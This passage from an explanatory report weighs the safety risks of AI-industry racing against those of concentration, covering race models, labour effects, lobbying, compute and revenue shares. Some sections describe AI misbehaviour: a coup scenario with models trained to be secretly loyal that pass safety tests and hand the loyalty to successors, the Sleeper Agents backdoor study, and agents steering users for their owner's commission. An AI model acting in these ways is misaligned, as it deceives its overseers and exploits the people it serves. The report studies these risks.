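The results also depend heavily on the assumed level of risk. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent risk for three racing labs. A common rule would then reduce the risk to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The labs' hurdle would be 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

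The prize also accounts for less of the problem at the lower risk. The prize and the hazard that labs impose on others make each other worse, so no single figure for the prize's share is right; it depends on which influence is removed first. In the main case, removing the prize's dependence on speed first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each lab first had to bear all the hazard from its own research, the risk would already fall to 33 per cent, and the prize would account for only 39 per cent of that reduction. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 per cent in the main case and 44 per cent at the lower risk. Making developers answer for the danger they create, for example through liability, could therefore help a great deal without reducing their number.

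The model fits less well for people who think the danger is very small. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ leads labs to choose the 50 per cent research share that Gan assumed. Discounting and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster than that, even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

Full open publication ends the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab publishes each capability finding at once, they all work from the same knowledge, so no lab can get ahead or improve its chance of the prize by speeding up. Each lab's research also makes every lab's models more advanced, so each lab accounts for the full increase in hazard. The condition becomes V = r for any number of labs, as it does under a common rule.

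Real releases fall well short of this. Gan notes that labs may publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Even a three-month head start would multiply the leader's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Releasing a model's weights also falls short, because the weights do not reveal all the research behind them. Still, the result seriously challenges the case for fewer developers, because the danger in Gan's model comes from private leads as well as from the number of competitors.

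Requiring more safety research would also reduce the risk, though labs would partly undo the effect by racing harder. If each of the three labs had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, it would stop using compute to serve customers and raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cut its research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require, the other two would slow from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If one lab cut to 10 per cent instead, it would achieve 30 per cent of the reduction from applying that limit to all three. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement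 of September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so it does not change the race in the model.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing only if the prize is large enough:

Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With three labs, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with four labs, only if it is worth more than eight times B. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. This adds to the case for fewer developers, because when one company is cautious, its competitors are more likely to slow down too if there are only one or two of them.

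### When two competitors are the worst case

Fewer developers are not safer in every model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), written a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, a single developer is still safest, but two is the most dangerous number, and adding more competitors makes each of them more careful.

Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and the player more likely to win a prize, but they also bring the technology closer to an unknown point at which it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

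If all the players start level, the extra chance of winning that one of them gets by loosening its restrictions is proportional to:

(N − 1)/N²

This is 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. In a larger field, a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for the player that caused it. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two players are the worst case if the prize is worth no more to them than avoiding a catastrophe. If the prize is worth more than that, three or more players can be worse than two.

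The same expression, (N − 1)/N², appears in Gan's calculation of how much a month's delay reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize. The models' conclusions differ because their assumptions about the danger differ. In Gan's main case, a lab with more rivals produces a smaller share of the total hazard. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's haste causes harm only if that firm wins. Polborn assumes that every player ends up with a working technology, and that the most reckless one can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins the prize. A player that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else therefore faces all the added danger, however many rivals it has.

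Polborn's assumption seems to better fit a world where several developers have powerful AI at once and any of them could lose control of it, while the others fit a world where the first developer to succeed determines the outcome. Frontier developers currently release models within weeks of one another, which looks more like Polborn's world, but a developer that automated its own research might get far ahead of the rest.

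Experiments have not yet established how the number of competitors affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up human volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe steps and faster, riskier ones. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they took the risky step. They took it more often after their opponent had done so, and exploratory results suggest that falling behind also encouraged it. The models may therefore overstate how carefully competitors weigh the danger and understate how much they copy each other. Every race had two players, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding a third.

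*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play similar races, including some with three to five players. The models differed in how their choices depended on who was ahead, and this pattern did not change steadily as the number of players increased. The results are exploratory, and some models failed to keep track of the state of the race even when they could recall its rules.

Polborn's model also suggests that it matters which developers leave. The equilibrium depends only on the developer that cares most about winning relative to avoiding catastrophe, because the others have to match its restrictions or fall behind. A merger between two cautious developers would leave the most reckless one in the race and, by reducing the number of competitors, could make it more reckless still. If that developer left instead, the others could be more careful.

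## The case that concentration is the greater danger

In the race models, building powerful AI without an accident counts as a success. The models leave out what the developer might then do to everyone else. People who consider concentration the greater danger worry about AI that works as its owner intended, when that owner has no serious competitor. Some also doubt that a dominant developer would notice its own mistakes.

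### Workers who lose twice

Economists usually expect a high price for a labour-saving machine to protect the workers it could replace, because firms buy fewer machines and keep more staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes conditions under which this protection disappears. Workers then lose once when AI takes their jobs and again when its supplier raises the price, which Athey and Scott Morton call double harm.

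The model describes a small country that buys AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in sector B, which make many slightly different products, can automate. Sector A cannot automate, and it takes in the unskilled workers who lose their jobs in sector B. The more of them it takes in, the less each one adds to output, so wages fall. For example, if former call-centre staff all looked for work in cafés and care homes, they would push down pay there.

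A firm in sector B either automates completely and needs no unskilled workers, or doesn't automate at all. A small rise in the price of AI therefore brings no jobs back. The firm pays more and passes the cost on to its customers.

The supplier can keep raising its price until firms would do better to return to human workers. With p for the fee per unit of output, the limit is:

p ≤ m − sw

Here m is the cost of making a unit without AI, and sw is the cost of the skilled labour an automated firm still needs. Widespread adoption lowers m because displaced workers accept lower pay.

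Suppose a unit takes $10 of unskilled labour and nothing else, AI can do the same work for $4, and wages fall by 30 per cent once every firm has automated. A firm that went back to human workers would now pay $7, so a monopolist can charge almost $7. Let displaced workers spend a quarter of their income on sector B's products, and hold the number of firms and all other prices fixed. With everything starting at 100, a worker's real wage is the money wage divided by (price/100)^¼:

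| | Money wage | Price of sector B's products | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI sold at $4 | 70 | 40 | 88 |
| AI sold at $7 | 70 | 70 | 77 |

At $7, a firm saves nothing by using AI instead of hiring people at the new wage, but the money it used to pay local workers now goes abroad.

The supplier can also charge each firm a fixed access fee, like an annual subscription. The number of firms in the model is proportional to Y/(F + φ), where Y is national income, F is a fixed fee that firms pay at home and φ is the access fee. If income stays the same, an access fee equal to F halves the number of firms, which leaves customers with half as many products to choose from. Firms that pay for access will tolerate only a lower fee per unit:

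p ≤ m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − sw

The number σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If σ is 5 and φ equals F, the $7 limit falls to $5.89. Each product then costs 16 per cent less, but in the model the loss of variety exactly cancels that gain. Capping only the fee per unit would therefore not help customers, because the supplier could take its profit through the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator would have to control both fees.

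Double harm also requires that sector B's products account for enough of people's spending, and that the supplier's profits leave the country or go to owners who spend little of them there. This fits a country that imports all its AI better than it fits the United States. Skilled and unskilled workers must also be able to replace one another fairly easily in sector A. If they instead complement each other, more expensive AI sends some skilled workers back to sector A, where they create work for unskilled ones. In a standard trade model, where every product sells at a fixed world price, double harm requires a more unusual pattern in which AI first replaces mainly unskilled workers and then, as it gets cheaper still, replaces skilled ones too.

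The main model's results depend heavily on automation being all-or-nothing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a different model, in which a monopolist uses the same mix of inputs as competing firms would but operates on a smaller scale. It displaces fewer people, so monopoly raises the wages of workers whom AI can replace, but it lowers total output and the wages of workers whom AI makes more productive. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, find a similar conflict between goals. A company that cared about overall welfare as well as profit should price AI closer to cost, while one that wanted to keep the labour market stable should at first charge more than a profit-maximising company.

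The two accounts may apply at different times. A high price for AI could persuade a company to keep its call centre open a little longer, but once the call centre has closed, a somewhat higher price is unlikely to make the company reopen it.

There is little direct evidence that market power in AI has harmed workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) that concentration in AI innovation is associated with higher concentration in sales, but that firms adopting older, non-generative AI did not gain significant market power. Cheap open-weight models also keep the price of routine AI work far below what a monopolist would charge. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, however, looks more like the situation in the model.

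### Influence over laws and information

A government could tax the profits from AI and use the money to support displaced workers. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, may give the owners enough political power to resist such a tax. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that an AI oligopoly threatens democracy.

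Large companies lobby to keep some issues off the political agenda and to stop or weaken regulation. They also lobby on matters outside their industry, such as tax and labour law. Narechania and Sitaraman add that these companies' owners and executives gain influence as individuals, and cite research on American politics which found that majority opinion has essentially no effect on policy when wealthy people disagree with it. Other political scientists dispute how much this matters, because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues. The research also predates the AI boom, so applying it to AI developers is an inference, though a plausible one.

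Delay makes the problem worse. When a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it confidently, and by the time they understand it, the companies behind it may be too powerful to regulate. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that governments need not wait, because the industry's basic structure changes much more slowly than its products.

Companies that depend on a developer are in a weak position to oppose it. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that developers now compete with their own customers. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude to makers of coding tools while selling its own tool, Claude Code. Narechania and Sitaraman recount that Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train AI models. A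 company that could lose an essential supplier may hesitate to complain to a regulator.

A few developers could also influence what people read and buy. In an opinion described in PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the French competition authority says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Even if the three companies had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 3 × 28² = 2,352.

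The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* announces a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard on whose interests AI agents serve. A lawyer or an estate agent has a legal duty to the client. An AI agent that books a flight has no such duty, so it might steer the traveller to an airline that pays the agent's owner a commission. It may also have more information than the airline about how much the traveller would pay. Hubbard distinguishes this from alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. A perfectly aligned agent can still exploit its user if the company that controls it wants it to.

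Hubbard recommends giving AI agents the legal duties of human agents who do the same work, auditing them, and promoting competition. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly favours agents that answer to users, supported by public access to compute and common technical standards to let independent agents work with the large platforms.

More competition alone might not be enough. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that when companies earn money from surveillance and manipulation, competition rewards the companies that do it best. Ten advertising-funded agents could compete to learn their users' weaknesses, while a single agent paid for by subscription might have no reason to. Competition helps more when users can tell which agent serves them well, which is hard when, for example, they never see the flights an agent left out.

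### Using AI to seize power

People who seize power have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may refuse to carry out illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A small group, or even one person, could then take control of an established democracy.

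A head of state could use AI to hold on to power fairly openly. The government would first replace many of its soldiers and officials with AI systems, and the leader would insist that these obey the leader alone, even when an order was illegal. Once the systems controlled enough of the armed forces, the leader could use them to stay in office after losing an election. This plan does not require a concentrated industry, and having many developers could even help, because the leader needs only one willing supplier. If each developer independently had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the leader would have a 67 per cent chance of finding a supplier among five developers, compared with 20 per cent if there were only one.

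The head of an AI company could instead train models to be secretly loyal. The models would pass the usual safety tests, help build their successors and give them the same loyalty. The army and the government would adopt the models without knowing about this loyalty, and the models would act only when enough of them were in place. The number of suppliers matters a great deal here, because a country that buys all its military AI from one company has no independent system to resist a compromised one. Davidson and his co-authors therefore advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers.

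Researchers have shown that one part of this plan is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment did not test whether a model could pass a loyalty on to its successors or conceal it from determined investigators.

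Senior people at a developer or in government could also keep the most capable models for themselves. They might use them to plan strategy, break into computer systems and design weapons, gaining power until nobody could stop them. The risk depends less on the number of developers than on how far ahead the best one is. Five developers would offer little protection if one had a private model the others could not match. Two evenly matched developers might each be able to detect and resist what the other was doing. Merging the leading developers into a single national project would remove that protection, even if it ended the race between them.

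These scenarios are inferences about AI that does not yet exist. A government could not replace most of its soldiers with today's systems, and people might notice the preparations and stop them. But someone who takes these risks seriously has reason to oppose a merger that looks attractive in the race models.

### Weaker checks and shared flaws

A developer with close rivals learns about its own models by comparing them with theirs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. On some factual tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Each company could see that the technology allowed a different balance between caution and usefulness. If there were only one developer, government testers could still examine its models,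 but without rival models for comparison they would find it harder to judge whether a flaw was avoidable.

Rivals also give employees who are worried about safety somewhere else to work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. With only one developer, someone in that position would have to stay or leave frontier work altogether. However, employees do not always use the option to leave in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days.

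If everyone uses the same model, its flaws affect everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a pandemic in which only one company can supply an AI system for diagnosis. A plausible but wrong answer could mislead doctors everywhere at once, and they would have no other system to check it against.

Suppose any model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everybody uses one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that the flaw affects everybody. If three models each serve a third of users, and their flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 27 per cent, and the average share of users affected is 10 per cent in both cases. Having several models helps if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, for example because hospitals with working systems can take patients from the others. If a single flawed model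 could cause a catastrophe for everyone, having three models would nearly triple the chance of one.

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Additional developers therefore add less diversity than their number suggests, especially if they train their models on similar data or on one another's outputs.

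### Inspecting a few firms

Supporters of a concentrated industry can reply that a few large developers are easier to regulate. A regulator with 30 qualified inspectors could send 15 to each of two companies, but only one to each of 30. It could also detect a large training run more easily if only a few companies could carry one out.

Large companies have more reason than small ones to try to control their regulator. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $100 million and a lobbying campaign to block it would cost $30 million. A lone developer would gain $70 million by paying for the campaign. One of five equal developers would save only $20 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so it would not pay for the campaign alone. The five could share the cost through a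 trade association, though each would prefer to let the others pay. By the same logic, a large developer also has more reason to prevent accidents, because it bears more of the harm itself.

Competing developers may also disagree in public. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, but the disagreement gave legislators expert opinions from both sides, which an industry with only one developer could not have provided.

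A regulator may also come to rely on the expertise of the company it oversees. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, the House transportation committee concluded after an investigation that Boeing had too much influence over its regulator. It also found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. Boeing hurried even though it had only one major rival, and its size did not make it easier to oversee.

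## Is frontier development concentrating? The evidence on compute, revenue and entry

The effect of a merger or a new developer depends on how concentrated the field already is, and the evidence on that is mixed. A few companies own a growing share of the world's AI chips, but the leading developers use fairly similar amounts of compute, and a different developer took the lead in revenue in 2026.

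### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 per cent, the equivalent of five million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had fallen.

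Nobody publishes a complete record of who buys AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and the other designers have sold, mainly from their reported revenue, and then divides the chips among the buyers. It checks analysts' estimates of the largest buyers' shares against those buyers' capital spending. After this check, Epoch AI raised the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11 to 13 per cent, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's chips during an AI boom.

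The upward trend is more certain than the exact figures. An earlier version of the estimate showed the five companies' share rising from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. The trend may be weakening, since Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, about half a per cent of the world's total. China's share is larger when compute is counted by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

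Even with five companies holding 71 per cent, ownership is not highly concentrated by the standard of US agencies. Google has 25 per cent and Meta about 10, which leaves 36 for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those three had 12 per cent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be:

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157

An uneven split would raise the index, and so would counting the smaller owners, but it would probably stay below 1,800.

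### Who uses them

These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 for the five developers with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 668 |
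| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squares add up to about 2,220, which is equivalent to about four and a half equal firms.

The evidence is best for SpaceXAI and OpenAI. Epoch AI directly tracks SpaceXAI's large data centres in Memphis. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI used the mix of processors Nvidia was selling at the time to estimate how many chips that would power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

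The estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence. The memo also implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's.

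For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI begins with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that about 69 per cent of it was already running. It then has to guess how much of that DeepMind used. Its central guesses are 35 per cent of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

Meta's estimate involves a similar guess, that its frontier lab uses about half of the company's working chips.

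These uncertainties hardly affect the index. Assuming the other figures are right, it would rise to about 2,450 if DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e and would be about 2,220 if it had only 1.01 million. The index for five firms cannot fall below 2,000, so any list of five will look highly concentrated.

Leaving out every other developer therefore overstates concentration. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose four Chinese developers each had a quarter of that. Including them would reduce the five American shares, while their small shares would add little when squared. The index would fall to about 1,690, below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The equal split among four developers is hypothetical, but it shows that the index depends heavily on which companies count as frontier developers.

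The figures also show little sign that one developer is pulling away from the others. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 DeepMind had 420,000 H100e, OpenAI 386,000 and Anthropic 209,000. Over the following year DeepMind's compute grew nearly fourfold, OpenAI's four and a half times and Anthropic's almost six times, so the smallest of the three grew fastest. But the 2024 figures are even less certain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000.

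### The developers' share of world compute

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but if new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five used 38 per cent of them. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, open-weight models and the systems of smaller developers.

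OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the compute in operation, and that share has been rising. If a developer's compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor G, a starting share s₀ becomes after t years:

s = s₀ × (g/G)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five.

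OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent growth in supply looks slower. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

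Such growth cannot continue for long. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can expand only as fast as the chip industry does. Epoch AI calculates that for the leaders to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Before reaching that limit, the leaders could make entry much harder by renting capacity that a newcomer would otherwise have used.

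### Revenue and customers

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue at both companies had grown by nearly half since the previous quarter. Google and Meta earn much of the return on their models through advertising and other products, so no comparable figures exist for them.

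Anthropic's figure is larger partly because it includes everything that cloud companies charge for its models, while OpenAI's does not. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies handled 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's sales of model use in 2025. If they handled a quarter of all its sales in the third quarter of 2026, excluding those sales would reduce Anthropic's revenue to about $13 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's.

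Anthropic took the lead very recently. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) compares the two companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue converted to an annual figure. At the end of 2025, Anthropic accounted for $9 billion of a combined run rate of about $30 billion. By August 2026, it accounted for $65 billion of $105 billion, so its share had risen from 30 to 62 per cent in eight months. If these two companies were the whole market, the concentration index would have fallen only from 5,800 to about 5,280, because it depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which company holds them.

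Run rates can be unreliable. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of September. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. A company with revenue of $10 billion in a quarter, growing steadily by 50 per cent a quarter, would end that quarter with an annual run rate of about $49 billion. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

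The companies have different customers too. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half of its revenue from consumers. Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from businesses that pay according to use, and by the end of October it had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, ranks it first among business AI suppliers, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI agrees with that order but does not rely on Menlo's market share figures. OpenAI would probably rank far ahead in consumer apps, since around a billion people use its products.

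OpenAI and Anthropic may still depend on investors despite their high revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic told investors that it had made an adjusted profit (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn*). The adjustments may matter a great deal, because Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, about five times its revenue. If investors stopped funding the companies, the number of independent developers could fall quickly even while sales were growing.

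### Companies that joined or left

The main changes in the leading group since the start of 2023 are:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| xAI | Began in March 2023, had a top-three model by August 2024, became part of SpaceX in 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 |
| Adept and Character.ai | Made similar deals with Amazon and Google in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 |
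| Meta | Reorganised its AI work in 2025 and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI |
| Moonshot | Released a model close to the best public ones in October 2026 |

Of the five developers with the most compute, only xAI is new since 2023, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of a larger business. Newcomers have done better on model performance. DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the leaders, although all the companies in China own far less compute than the five American developers use.

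Rivals also rent compute from one another, which can change their relative strength without any firm entering or leaving the market. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Moving that much from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures would raise the index from 2,220 to 2,360. SpaceXAI might still grow, because SpaceX also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e.

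The deal has since become much larger. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month in total once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The 90-day notice periods cannot begin until January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so Anthropic could start losing this compute in early April 2027. Some of the long-term capacity meant to replace it will arrive later and depends on suppliers raising money or finishing buildings.

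Google has ties with all four of its main rivals. It rents compute to Anthropic, has signed cloud deals with OpenAI and Meta, and rents capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic could hardly have grown as it did without such arrangements, but they also mean that the five companies cannot be counted as five independent competitors.

By November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expected about half to fall due by the end of 2030. Parekh's breakdown of the draft prospectus includes $111 billion for Google's cloud and $110 billion for Amazon's. A newcomer would have to make commitments on a similar scale to rent as much computing. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That would make it less dependent on its rivals, but few other companies could afford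 to do the same.

### Four possible futures

The market is still changing, and *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four ways it could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies catch up, and models become cheap, like medicines after their patents expire | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, as barrels of oil are, but only very large companies can produce them |
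| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: different developers lead in different fields, helped by private data | Big AI: each generation costs more, and only the richest companies can stay at the frontier |

Gahntz argues that Big AI is the only one of these futures in which the leading developers could earn enough to justify their valuations. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. Investors are therefore betting on a lasting oligopoly, though they could be wrong.

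Low prices alone would not rule out concentration. Competition pushes prices down in both Generic AI and Brent Crude AI, but in Brent Crude AI only a few companies can afford to compete. Rising costs fit both Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Telling these futures apart requires looking at prices and entry together.

If models were interchangeable, customers would switch whenever a rival charged less, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the model. Anthropic's prices were far above that cost in early 2026. According to Kahn, its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on computing to serve its customers. Its research computing cost another $9.7 billion. A large margin over running costs could still be temporary, especially while compute is scarce. The margin would be stronger evidence of Big AI if it lasted after several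 rivals had matched Anthropic's models on the hardest work. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic's growth slowed over the same period, so at least some customers seem to respond to price.

Specialized Frontiers would show up as lasting differences in which developer leads each field. One developer might keep the best model for drug design and another for engineering, even after general models improved, because each had data nobody else could get. The split between Anthropic's business customers and OpenAI's consumers is weak evidence of this, because it could result from sales strategy or habit, and both companies sell general-purpose models.

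Entry is the best test of how much capital a developer needs. To pass it, a company without a rich parent company or years of accumulated compute would have to match the leaders on difficult tasks and keep up through their next few releases. A lasting oligopoly would look unlikely if several companies did this, but Big AI would become more plausible if followers fell further behind as the leaders took more of the world's compute. So far, open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the leaders.

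## Do competing developers hold back when the danger is shared?

If frontier development settles into a lasting oligopoly, the remaining companies might restrain one another without any rule requiring it. A developer that expects to face the same few rivals for years has to consider how they will respond if it speeds up. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that even bitter rivals can hold back when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. Most of the race models described earlier exclude this possibility because each developer chooses only once.

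### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not start again. In the new model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold is the level that safety research has reached. It rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the firms.

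There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below this threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing models remain risky until safety research catches up.

With Aᵢ for a firm's own capability and Aⱼ for its rival's, the firm earns profit at the rate:

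exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

Here α measures how fast a firm's profit rises with its own progress, and β measures how fast that profit falls with its rival's progress. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both firms pace, which in this model means moving exactly as fast as safety research. Their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) a year and they face no danger. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β a year until a disaster ends them. Let λ be the hazard of racing, which is roughly the probability of disaster in a year when that probability is small. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, so pacing is at least as profitable if:

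λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

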